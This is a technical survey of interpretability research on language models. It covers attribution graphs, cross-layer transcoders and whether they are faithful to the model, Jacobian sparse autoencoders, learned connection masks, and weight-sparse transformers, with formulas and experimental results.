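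The simplified graph has three main paths, starting from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Attention heads carry information from each word to the end of the prompt, where it activates features for saying that word's first letter in its position (D first, A second and G third). The D and A features feed into a group for saying "DA" followed by something else. These groups then lead to a "say DAG" group, which raises the logit for "DAG". Other features, which respond to being inside an acronym or just after an N at the start of one, also promote the answer. The word "National" has very little influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mostly affects where the attention heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

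To test this account, the researchers reversed the sign of a supernode's features in the original model and observed the effect on the other supernodes. Reversing the features for each word suppressed the features for its initial, and the "DA" supernode responded to reversing either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. But reversing the "second letter A" supernode, which contains a single feature, had only a minor effect on the output. The researchers had to set it to −5 times its normal value to see a clear effect.

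A second example is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. In the graph, one path computes the last digit, others estimate the size of the answer, and their results combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit was unchanged, and the last digit was the one you get by adding 9 to itself. This seems to support the graph, but suppressing the features for 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that the same logic predicts, and the researchers warn against reading too much into such numbers.

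### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs freeze attention, so they don't show why a head attended where it did. For the multiple-choice question "In what year did World War II end?", with 1945 as option B, the graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on the tokens after "(B)". It doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to attention patterns.

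Error nodes can also hide important parts of the computation. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all of the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led the model to refuse. Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, which sometimes matter. For example, known names suppress Claude's "can't answer" features, and explaining a made-up answer may require knowing why those features were off.

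A graph also covers a single prompt, and different prompts may involve different features even when the model seems to do the same thing. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Virtual weights should in principle give a description that holds for every prompt, but interference weights get in the way. The researchers partly corrected for this by multiplying the weight from feature i to feature j by

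E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

which is the average value of feature i, counting most heavily the tokens where feature j is strongly active. Many more of the top connections then made sense. The correction also gave a high rank to some connections whose virtual weights were tiny, which means that it partly measures which features occur together.

### Open transcoders

Companies made much of the later testing possible by releasing their tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that makes attribution graphs of open models and lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations.

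In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced transcoders for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes skip transcoders for five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) for only the two smallest, because CLTs take more compute. Every pair of layers needs its own decoder, so a 62-layer model like the largest Gemma 3 would need 1,953 decoders instead of 62. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip. Outside groups can now train their own CLTs with *CLT-Forge* (2026), another open library.

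How well a replacement model matches the original depends heavily on the test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for the smallest Qwen3 model (600 million parameters) on a narrow set of prompts about storing and using memories. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November survey, still puts agreement on varied text at about 50%. The advantage of cross-layer transcoders over per-layer ones may also depend on the setting. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that the two performed about equally well, and that both got worse when they replaced every layer at once.

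### Does the substitute work the same way?

Matching outputs is a weak test, because different procedures can give the same answers. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can go wrong even when it has only one layer to copy. The layer computes the absolute value of each input separately, which takes two simple units per input:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

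When trained on random inputs, the transcoder finds exactly these units. Olah then made an input with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature for this input that produces the right answer. The sparsity penalty is lower for one active feature than for three, so it favors memorizing the input, although the original layer treats this input like any other.

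The difference shows up in the Jacobian. Each output of the original layer depends only on its own input, while the memorized feature in the transcoder makes each of the three outputs depend on all three inputs. Adding a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians removed the feature in this example. Olah doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, because superposition adds many small entries to the Jacobian that an explanation should leave out.

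Olah also points out that a transcoder can only diverge so far from the model, since it has to match the model's true state after each layer. This is a good argument for ordinary transcoders, but it is weaker for cross-layer ones, where a feature at layer 1 can supply the output of layer 10 without any intermediate steps. The sparsity penalty even encourages this. For example, if c and λ are both 1, a feature with value 1 that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined decoder of length 2, so its penalty is tanh(2), or 0.96. If four features with value 1 each write a vector of length 1 to one layer instead, their total penalty is 4 tanh(1), or 3.05.

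*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, shows this happening in a small hand-built model. The model computes whether exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Its first layer checks each pair, and its second layer combines the two results. The CLT reproduced every output, but its first-layer features recognized whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final answer directly, while its second-layer features were never active. Anyone reading the CLT's circuit would conclude that the model looks up the answer in one step.

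The evidence from real language models is less conclusive. When Gemma 2 2B recites a common software licence and reaches the word "sell", a graph from per-layer transcoders includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The graph from cross-layer transcoders looks like plain memorization, with most connections running straight from the earliest layers. The verb features were also active on other texts, and changing them changed the form of the verb, so they seem to be real. But nobody knows how the model does this, and the per-layer graph could also be misleading.

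Ameisen and colleagues anticipated this problem. On the Copenhagen prompt, the per-layer graph shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and they wrote that if the model really does this, the cross-layer graph is unfaithful. They hoped that training on varied text and having to match every layer would limit the problem, and they relied on experiments to detect any remaining cases. In tests on 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

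This is decent evidence, but other results from the same work are more worrying. When the researchers perturbed both the original model and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew from layer to layer, and the largest CLTs did slightly worse than smaller ones. The experiments on individual graphs were also quite lenient, because the researchers usually changed whole supernodes and picked the range of layers that had the biggest effect. With attention frozen, a direct edge is almost certain to pass, so only the effects further along are a real test.

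Shabalin and Piotrowski made a more direct comparison in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (October 2026). They studied 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. In late layers, these copies typically made up about half or more of the active features. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron copies alone scored just as well, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

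Most of the other features also depended on the random start. When the researchers trained a million-feature transcoder twice with different starts, only about 22,000 features appeared both times, and nearly half of those were neuron copies. This makes it hard to believe that the dictionary describes the model's own parts.

They also tried using the neurons directly, keeping only the most active ones at each layer and training a linear map to correct the result. The model's predictions then had a lower KL divergence from the original's than with transcoders, but the MLP outputs were less accurate. This comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because they trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence, while standard transcoder training only targets the MLP's output. The transcoders were better at picking out specific phrases. For about three quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, the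 best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, which was true of almost no neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski checked only two cross-layer transcoders and found that the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They take this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't reflect the model's own computation.

### Mixtures of linear transforms

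Part of the mismatch arises because each active transcoder feature can only write one fixed direction. With 50 active features, the transcoder's Jacobian has at most 50 independent rows, while the MLP's own Jacobian can have thousands. This also affects how a transcoder represents arithmetic. For the sum 36 + 59, the CLT had a separate feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", and covering every pair of final digits this way would take 100 features. The model may use a more compact method, such as rotating a representation of one number by an amount that depends on the other.

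In 2025 Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, proposed replacing the MLP with units that can express such an operation:

f(x) = Σₜ φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The first factor works like an ordinary feature and determines whether unit t is active and how strongly. The unit then multiplies the input x by a matrix, rather than writing a fixed direction. Vₜ reduces x to between 32 and 512 numbers, and Uₜ expands these into a full-sized output. The same unit can therefore write different directions for different inputs.

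On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest of these mixtures reconstructed the MLP's output better than transcoders with the same number of active units that were trained with 1,024 times as much computation. In the 18-layer model, the mixtures' Jacobians were also much closer to the MLP's than the transcoders' were. The transcoders' Jacobians matched the MLP's less well as the transcoders grew, which is consistent with the results for large CLTs. The two kinds of network had the same total number of parameters, but counting active units favors the mixtures and makes them look sparser than they are, because a single active transform can do far more than a single active feature.

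The readability of the transforms is also uncertain. Lindsey and colleagues, who call the work preliminary, found it about as easy to say when a transform is active as when a feature is. For example, one transform was active on periods and another on Spanish text. They found it harder to describe what a transform does. They trained SAEs before and after the layer and listed the pairs of features that each transform connected most strongly, but the lists made little sense, probably because of interference weights. Labelling the edges of an attribution graph with the transforms that carry them worked better, though some labels added little, such as a "France" transform carrying the edge from "France" to "Paris". The training penalty limits how many transforms are active on a token, but each transform can still connect any number of features.

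## Training features to have few connections

Unlike transcoder training, two other methods penalize the connections between features. The Jacobian SAE (Farnik et al., ICML 2025) keeps the model's own MLP and learns features on either side of it that have few connections through it. Jacob Drori's sparsely-connected cross-layer transcoder covers every layer of a small model and learns which virtual weights to switch off.

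### The Jacobian penalty

A Jacobian SAE is a pair of TopK SAEs, one on an MLP's input x and the other on its output y. If s is the list of feature values at the input, the feature values at the output are

t = TopK(E′ · MLP(Ds + b) + b′)

Here D and b are the first SAE's decoder and offset, and E′ and b′ are the second SAE's encoder and offset. The function turns input features back into an activation vector, runs the model's real MLP on it and encodes the result as output features. Its Jacobian J has one entry for each pair of features, Jᵢⱼ = ∂tᵢ/∂sⱼ. If Jᵢⱼ is 0.4, raising input feature j by 0.1 raises output feature i by about 0.04.

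Both SAEs train together on the loss

MSE(x, x̂) + MSE(y, ŷ) + (λ/k²) Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

The first two terms are the mean squared errors of the two reconstructions, k is the number of active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting λ = 0 gives two ordinary SAEs.

The penalty uses absolute values because they favor a few large entries over many small ones. In the earlier example with features for French text and for questions, the layer's matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the absolute values of its entries add up to 8. Written in terms of the French and question directions, each scaled to length 1, the same matrix has rows (4, 0) and (0, 2), which add up to 6. The penalty is therefore lower for the features with fewer connections. A penalty on squares would be the same for both, because the squares of the entries add up to 20 either way.

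Training could lower this penalty without removing any connections by halving every output feature's value and doubling the length of its decoder direction. This would halve the Jacobian but leave the reconstruction unchanged. To prevent this, Farnik and colleagues rescale every decoder direction to length 1 after each training step.

They also had to change the MLP's input. At first, the MLP received the first SAE's reconstruction, and the second SAE learned from the MLP's output. Early in training the reconstruction was meaningless, so the second SAE had nothing useful to learn from, and its data shifted whenever the first SAE changed. In the final version the MLP receives the real activations, which made training more stable and means that both SAEs learn to describe vectors that occur in the unmodified model.

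### Avoiding a trillion derivatives

The full Jacobian is far too large to compute. With 32,000 features on each side, it has about a billion entries per token, or about a trillion for a batch of 1,000 tokens.

Nearly all of these entries can be ignored. The TopK rule holds inactive output features at zero, and a small enough change to the input leaves them there, so their derivatives are zero. To handle inactive input features, Farnik and colleagues apply the TopK rule to s before decoding it. This doesn't change s, which already has only 32 nonzero values, but it makes the derivative with respect to every inactive input zero. They justify this step on the grounds that switching on a 33rd feature would give a list that the first SAE could never produce. This leaves a block of 32 × 32 = 1,024 entries per token.

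The chain rule gives a short formula for this block. Suppose input feature j, with decoder direction dⱼ, rises by a small amount δ. The MLP's input moves by δdⱼ. Neuron n reads the direction wₙ, so the number going into its nonlinearity σ moves by δ(wₙ · dⱼ). Its activation moves by that amount times σ′(pₙ), the slope of σ at the neuron's current input pₙ. The neuron writes the direction uₙ, and output feature i reads the direction e′ᵢ. Adding up all the neurons and dividing by δ gives

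Jᵢⱼ = Σₙ (e′ᵢ · uₙ) σ′(pₙ) (wₙ · dⱼ)

when both features are active, and zero otherwise. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, so the sum simply runs over the active neurons. Pythia models use a smoother function, but the formula is the same.

In matrix form, the block is

J = (E′W₂) · diag(σ′(p)) · (W₁D)

with only the 32 active rows of E′ and the 32 active columns of D. W₁ and W₂ are the MLP's two matrices, and diag(σ′(p)) multiplies each neuron's row by its slope. This takes three matrix multiplications, whereas automatic differentiation would need a separate backward pass for each of the 32 output features.

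To compare training times for Jacobian and ordinary SAEs, Farnik and colleagues trained ten of each kind for Pythia-70m on 100 million tokens, using one consumer graphics card. A Jacobian pair took 72 minutes on average, and a single ordinary SAE took 33. Two ordinary SAEs would take about 66 minutes, so the penalty adds less than a tenth to the training time.

### Results on Pythia models

The main experiments used Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The penalty makes entries small but never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues counted how many exceeded a small threshold, such as 0.01. Far fewer entries exceeded the threshold with Jacobian SAEs than with ordinary SAEs.

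A stronger penalty makes the Jacobian sparser but the reconstructions worse. Nearly all of the decline is in the output SAE's reconstructions, for reasons that remain unclear. In Pythia-410m, the best trade-off was at a penalty weight λ near 0.5, where the Jacobian was much sparser than with ordinary SAEs and the model's cross-entropy loss was only slightly worse. In Pythia-70m, the best trade-off was near λ = 1, and all of the quality measures got worse beyond that.

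The features were about as easy to explain as ordinary ones, according to the automated test that Heap and colleagues showed random networks can pass. The connections are harder to judge. In Pythia-410m, one of the strongest connections links two features that are both active just before the "'t" of a negative contraction, on tokens such as "didn" and "couldn". Another links two features for "non-", and a third links two features for pieces of German names. A slightly more informative connection links a feature that is weakly active on "there" and strongly active on verbs like "may" and "would" after it to a feature that is active on both "there" and the verbs.

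In most of these examples, the two features respond to the same thing, so the connection shows the MLP passing a signal along more than computing something new. Farnik and colleagues say that such pairs were generally interpretable, but that interpreting them properly is a subtle problem, which they leave to later work. One reader commented under *[PAPER] Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, the post that announced the method on the forum LessWrong, that the work would be more compelling with a clear win on some interpretability measure or a striking example, and the reply was "Completely agree!"

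### When a slope misses a connection

A sparse computation always has a sparse Jacobian, but a sparse Jacobian can come from a computation that isn't sparse, because its entries are slopes, which describe only the effects of small changes. Suppose an output is ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 5) and both inputs are 2. Both slopes are zero, but raising either input to 4 would raise the output to 1.

Farnik and colleagues tested how often this matters by subtracting 1 from an input feature, a large change since the median value was 2.5. For 97.7% of ten million pairs in Pythia-410m, the slope predicted the change in the output feature almost exactly. They also plotted 10,000 of these relationships in Pythia-70m. About 88% were straight lines, 10% were straight lines with a jump to or from zero, and 2% had another shape. Most failures came from the jumps, where lowering the input pushed an output feature out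 of the top 32.

This is good evidence about pairs of features that are already active, but the test leaves out output features that the change would switch on. The jumps that the slope misses also add up. They occurred in about 2% of pairs in Pythia-70m, so with 32 active output features, changing one input feature would remove about 0.7 of those features on average. The slope can therefore miss an important part of what most changes do, even though it is right for almost every pair.

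Ordinary SAEs have the same problem. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, set single features to zero in five public pairs of TopK SAEs for small Pythia models, with the SAEs in each pair one layer apart. This changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. When it did, the features that switched on or off accounted for about 73% to 84% of the squared change in feature values. These SAEs had no Jacobian penalty, and a whole layer, including attention, lay between them, so the figures may not apply to Jacobian SAEs.

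Li's correction adds the predicted change to the score of every feature, active or not, and then applies the TopK rule again. This cut the median error for one pair of SAEs from 0.74 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. But the corrected prediction did worse than the uncorrected one at estimating how the model's preference between verb forms would change. Features that switch on or off move the reconstruction further than the model's own activations move, so much of the jumping seems to come from the TopK rule and not from the model. In a pair of SAEs that used a ReLU instead, features crossing zero made up only 5% of the change.

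### Small entries and shrinking ones

Another weakness of counting entries above a threshold is that the entries below it can still matter together, as with virtual weights. If an output feature has 30 connections just under 0.01, and each input has a value of 2.5, those connections could contribute up to 0.75 in total.

The other weakness is that the count falls when all the entries shrink, even if the pattern of connections stays the same. Farnik and colleagues checked for this by comparing different norms of the Jacobian. Suppose an output feature has one connection of 0.4 and 31 of 0.01, for a total of 0.71. Halving every entry halves both the total and the largest entry, while removing the small connections lowers the total to 0.4 and leaves the largest entry unchanged. In Pythia-70m, the penalty mostly removed small connections. Norms that depend on the whole distribution fell, and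 those that depend mainly on the largest entries stayed about the same, though the Jacobian also shrank slightly.

That check compared Jacobian SAEs with ordinary ones, so it doesn't settle the comparison between trained and random models, which is some of the best evidence that sparse connections reflect something the model has learned. Farnik and colleagues found that trained models had sparser Jacobians even with ordinary SAEs, and that adding the penalty helped trained models more than random ones. But a reader of the LessWrong post pointed out that if training only multiplied an MLP's output by a small constant, fewer Jacobian entries would pass the threshold and the trained MLP would look sparser. The reader added that dividing the entries by their overall size wouldn't fully solve this, because stretching the model's activations along one direction also changes some entries without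 changing the computation. The reply accepted much of this and said that more data on the random models would be useful, but that the comparison was not a central claim.

### Cutting the weak connections

A more direct test is to remove the weak connections and see whether the model still works. *SCALAR* (Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for this. It ranks the connections between two SAEs by their estimated effect, keeps only the strongest n, and measures the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original model's. The score is the area under the curve of KL divergence as n goes from 1 to all 262,144 connections, so a low score means that a few connections are enough.

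Fillingham and colleagues tested Jacobian SAEs on a tiny four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. The score, summed over the model's four MLPs, was 8.5% better than with ordinary TopK SAEs. The gain came entirely from the two middle layers, which improved by 24.5% and 9.6%. The last layer got 14% worse, and the first got about seven times worse, though its score started so low that this hardly affects the total. These gains are modest, considering that the researchers chose the best of twelve penalty strengths for each layer.

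The benchmark also shows why the gains are so small. In the third layer, the strongest penalty cut the score to less than a tenth of its original value when compared with the same model running on the SAEs' full reconstructions. Compared with the original model, the score became about 2.6 times worse. The penalty made the connections much easier to cut, but it made the reconstructions so inaccurate that the predictions were worse overall. In the last layer, the penalty didn't help by either measure.

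A different penalty might work better, because an L1 penalty also shrinks the large entries, as it did in early SAEs. The LessWrong post reports tests of about a dozen alternatives, in which one called SCAD, which levels off for large entries, gave a slightly better trade-off. Farnik and colleagues kept the L1 penalty for simplicity.

### Sparse autoencoders or a sparse model

Another reader of the post asked whether the method makes the right thing sparse, since it seemed to simplify the autoencoders' computation rather than the language model's. If so, the reader asked, why not just prune the model's weights?

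The language model doesn't change, but the penalized function contains its real MLP, with all of its weights. The SAEs only determine which directions count as the MLP's inputs and outputs. In the French example, the same matrix has two connections instead of four when the directions are chosen better. Pruning, by contrast, produces a different model, and its zeros don't necessarily mean fewer connections between features.

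The objection still has some force. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, training might find a set that scores well on the penalty but has little to do with how the model's computation is organized. The random-model comparison is meant to address this worry, because if SAEs could produce sparse connections regardless of the model's structure, they should do as well on random MLPs. Doubts about that comparison therefore affect whether the connections reflect the model's computation, not just how sparsity should be measured.

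The LessWrong post describes the method partly as a test of whether sparse connections exist at all. It speculates that if no choice of features gave sparse connections, even an AI researcher far better than people could offer only explanations with thousands of interacting parts, which nobody would understand. The post concludes that sparse connections do exist, at least in MLPs. This seems right by the penalty's own measure, but *SCALAR* makes it less clear that one can remove the remaining connections.

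### Gated MLPs, attention and more layers

Most recent language models have gated MLPs, in which one set of neurons multiplies another. If g = W_g x and v = W_v x, the output is W₂(σ(g) ⊙ v), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The product rule then gives

J = E′W₂ · [diag(σ′(g) ⊙ v) W_g + diag(σ(g)) W_v] · D

which takes four matrix multiplications instead of three. Farnik and colleagues expected this extension to be fairly easy, and the formula bears them out. Whether the connections would be as sparse is a separate question. One commenter suspected that they might not be, since there is evidence that transcoders work less well on gated MLPs.

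Extending the method beyond the MLP is harder. Fillingham and colleagues extended the formula to include the residual stream, which adds the MLP's input to its output. This turns the middle of the product into an identity matrix plus the MLP's term. But layer normalization divides by a quantity that depends on every entry of the vector, and they found that its Jacobian required too much computation at every training step. They therefore replaced layer normalization in their model with a function that treats each entry separately. Attention is harder still because each position can depend on all earlier ones. For GPT-2 small with 1,024 tokens, the full Jacobian of one attention layer would have about 600 billion entries and take up 2.25 terabytes.

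These computational demands matter mainly for training. To measure connections in a trained pair of SAEs, Li computed slopes across whole layers with one derivative calculation per active feature, holding all other token positions fixed.

Fillingham and colleagues proposed the "staircase SAE" as an alternative that needs no derivatives. The SAE at each layer reuses all the features from earlier layers and adds new ones. A feature that passes through the residual stream can then remain one feature instead of turning into several slightly different ones. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each kind from GPT-2 small, human judges found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

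The headline improvement for staircase SAEs is 63% across whole transformer layers, but this is based on a score divided by the number of possible connections. In the last layer of the tiny model, the staircase pair has 20 times as many possible connections as an ordinary pair. The area under its curve, where smaller is better, was about 2.3 times larger, but dividing by 20 turns this into an 89% improvement. Without the division, staircase SAEs were 29% worse over all four layers, though they were 19% better across the MLPs and the residual stream alone.

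*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) trains the features at each layer to predict those at the next. The first stage uses 64 active features per token and trains them to predict the next layer's activations. The second stage uses 32 and trains the layers in reverse order, starting with the last, which learns to match the model's output probabilities. At each earlier layer, the features produce a predicted activation vector, the next layer's encoder converts it into features, and the loss measures how far these are from the true ones.

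They tested this on eight models, the largest being Gemma 2 2B, and measured how much of each feature's total virtual weight went to its five strongest connections. The weights were more concentrated than with the seven other methods they compared, including cross-layer transcoders. Since the training objective almost requires this, they don't treat it as evidence that the features are easier to understand. The method doesn't penalize connections; it makes features at neighbouring layers correspond, and any sparsity between them is a side effect.

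### Learning which virtual weights to keep

The strong connections in a Jacobian SAE can also change from token to token, which is the same problem that sparse activations have. The variation may not be extreme. In Pythia-410m, the standard deviation of a connection's strength across tokens was about 0.0009 on average, compared with an average size of 0.0019. This is weak evidence, though, because most pairs of features were active together only a few times in the sample.

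Drori's method requires the connections to be the same on every text. It uses a cross-layer transcoder for the MLPs and an SAE for the output of each attention layer. Training sets a mask entry of 1 or 0 for every virtual weight between an earlier feature and a later one. If the entry is 0, the two features have no direct connection on any text, so nobody has to pick a threshold afterwards.

The network can run in two ways. In the ordinary forward pass, each transcoder and SAE reads the model's real activations. In the sparse pass, features get their values from earlier features through the masked weights. Leaving out offsets, the features at one place are

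z̃ = TopK(Σᵤ (Mᵤ ⊙ Vᵤ) z̃ᵤ)

where the sum covers all the earlier transcoders and SAEs, z̃ᵤ is the list of features in one of them, Vᵤ is the table of virtual weights from those features, and Mᵤ is the mask. If a feature has three inputs with values 2, 1 and 4, virtual weights 0.5, 0.02 and −0.3, and masks 1, 0 and 1, its score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The negative connection remains because it affects the result.

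For connections that pass through attention, the virtual weight also includes the head's linear map, and the model's attention to the earlier token scales the contribution. Like an attribution graph, the sparse pass copies the attention patterns and normalization divisors from the original model without explaining them. Every feature also receives the embeddings directly, and these inputs stay dense.

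Learning a mask of zeros and ones is hard because gradient descent needs slopes, and a jump between 0 and 1 has no useful slope. Drori gives each connection an adjustable number ℓ and passes it through a sigmoid, a smooth curve from 0 to 1. The mask is 1 if the result is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. To compute gradients, Drori treats the mask as if it were the smooth value, a common trick called a straight-through estimator. For example, ℓ = 0.4 gives a smooth value of about 0.6, so the connection is on. If the penalty pushes ℓ below zero, the connection switches off.

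Each training step runs both passes and combines four loss terms:

- the reconstruction error of the ordinary pass;
- the reconstruction error of the sparse pass;
- a faithfulness term that keeps the sparse pass close to the ordinary one;
- a penalty on the number of connections left on.

The ordinary pass addresses two problems with training on the sparse pass alone. Early in training, errors would accumulate from layer to layer, giving later layers badly corrupted inputs. The transcoders could also learn to reproduce the model's activations by a different method from the model's own. The ordinary pass makes this much harder because every transcoder has to work from the model's real activations. It is still possible, since ordinary cross-layer transcoders can take shortcuts too.

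Drori tried the method on Pythia-70m with different penalties on the mask. The reconstruction error fell as the number of connections rose, but levelled off above the error of standard SAEs and transcoders. Even with every connection on, the sparse pass leaves out whatever the earlier features failed to reconstruct, and these errors compound from layer to layer.

Many features also died during training, more in the sparse pass than in the ordinary one. SAEs and transcoders trained in the standard way lost about as many features as the ordinary pass, so the mask probably doesn't cause most of the problem. The dead features still make the results hard to interpret, because a dictionary with few live features reconstructs poorly regardless of its connections.

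In the run that Drori examined most closely, the median live feature had about 100 incoming connections. Many features had a recognizable meaning, such as capitalized words after "of", function definitions, or line breaks in lists of categories, though at least one had no visible pattern. The strongest connections often made sense too, but Drori doubted that they offered much more insight than the largest virtual weights between ordinary SAE features. The experiment didn't compare the two. Drori expected obvious gains only below about 20 connections per feature.

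Memory is the main obstacle to larger models. Each pair of dictionaries needs a mask entry for every pair of features, so doubling the size of the dictionaries quadruples the memory. With 32,000 features in each, a single mask has about a billion entries, and the number of masks grows with the square of the number of layers. Drori suggested training without masks at first, then keeping perhaps 1,000 candidate connections per feature, chosen by how often features occur together. This would cut each mask from about a billion entries to 32 million, but like similar filters, it might discard inhibitory connections.

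Another proposal is to compute virtual weights only between features that are active in the ordinary pass, much as Jacobian SAEs do. The sparse pass would then depend on the ordinary pass to determine which features to include, so it could no longer run as a standalone model. A compromise would be for the sparse pass to select from a somewhat larger set of features with high scores in the ordinary pass.

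Even with enough memory, the mask can't fix poorly chosen features. Drori saw cases where feature splitting hid the direction that later layers used. Matryoshka SAEs train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. This reduces splitting by preserving more of the broad features, but it doesn't solve Bushnaq's problem of counting "animal" and "elephant" twice.

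## Training transformers with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (released November 2025, ICML 2026), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly every weight is zero. Every method described so far, by contrast, takes a finished model and looks for a description of it with few connections. In the weight-sparse models, the features are the model's own neurons and the entries of its residual stream, so there is no dictionary to train and no reconstruction error.

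Sparse weights also discourage superposition. A neuron in a dense model can read a little from every entry of the residual stream, so the model can spread a concept over hundreds of entries. If each neuron can read only a few entries, most neurons would pick up only a small part of a concept stored that way, so keeping the concept in one place works better.

Leo Gao, who led the work, explains why the researchers chose weight sparsity in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*. Jacobian SAEs also aim for sparse connections, but zero weights guarantee that the connections are sparse and that there are no interference weights. Gao considers having to train a new model a downside, but the researchers accept it because the circuits are so clean.

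### Keeping only the largest weights

The models follow the design of GPT-2. Most have 8 layers, a residual stream with 2,048 entries and a context limit of 256 tokens. Their training data consists of 25 billion tokens of fairly ordinary Python code and 10 billion tokens of especially simple and repetitive Python code, all generated by two versions of GPT-4.

In each training step, AdamW, a standard optimizer, first adjusts every weight to lower the cross-entropy loss. The software then keeps the k entries furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2, a matrix with entries 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 becomes 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The software keeps the same fraction of entries in every matrix, including the token embeddings.

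A weight that has dropped to zero can become nonzero again, because the optimizer still computes a gradient for it. In the example, if the next update moves the third entry from 0 to 0.6, that entry stays and the −0.5 becomes zero instead. But if the update moves the third entry only to 0.4, it goes back to zero.

Gao and colleagues start with a dense model and lower k steadily over the first half of the run, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. With a final target of 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, about half of the weights are still nonzero a quarter of the way through the run. They also multiply the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, by 1/√k, a factor that grows about 32-fold for that target. Without this factor, the gradual schedule brought no benefit.

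Some neurons lose all their connections during training and no longer have any effect. To reduce this, the training code keeps at least four nonzero weights for each neuron and attention channel. This made the loss slightly worse and had an unclear effect on interpretability, so the researchers were not sure they would do it again.

The activations are also mildly sparse. At the input and output of each attention layer and MLP, and at the steps in between, a function called AbsTopK keeps the quarter of the values furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between loss and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

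One part of the model stays dense, a table with a number for every pair of tokens, about 4.2 million in all. It adjusts the predictions based only on the latest token. The table is easy to understand, and with it the sparse weights don't have to encode which token usually follows which.

### Isolating a circuit

A node in these models is a single number. It can be an MLP neuron, or one entry of the residual stream at the point where a component reads it or writes to it. Gao and colleagues call these entries channels. Attention heads also have channels, and these nodes are the entries of the head's query, key and value vectors. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each token up to that point to determine where to attend, and then copies information in the form of a value vector.

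Every nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge, so a neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

To find out which nodes a behaviour needs, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it chooses between a colon and a comma depending on whether the code is inside a dictionary or a list. In another, it chooses between `.add` and `+=` depending on whether a variable was defined earlier as a set or a string.

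For each task, they learn a mask that keeps or deletes each node. If xᵢ is the node's activation and x̄ᵢ is its average over the training text, the masked model uses

xᵢ → mᵢxᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)x̄ᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if an adjustable number τᵢ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Deleting a node is therefore mean ablation. The mask is the same for every prompt and token position, so unlike an attribution graph, the resulting circuit has to work for the whole task.

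The researchers train the numbers τᵢ, while leaving the model's weights alone, to minimize

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

They get gradients through the jump from 0 to 1 with the same kind of straight-through estimator that Drori used for connections. Their search for good settings starts with c = 0.0001, which makes deleting 100 nodes worthwhile if the task loss rises by less than 0.01. They then adjust the number of nodes until the circuit just meets a target loss, usually 0.15, which is the loss of a circuit that always gives the right token a probability of 86%.

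For each combination of model and task, Gao and colleagues ran the pruning 256 times with different settings, and the results improved greatly from the early runs to the late ones. The resulting circuits were much smaller than those they got by ranking nodes by estimated effect. The pruned models were often over- or underconfident, so as a last step they rescaled and shifted the logits. They say it's unclear whether this step is justified in general.

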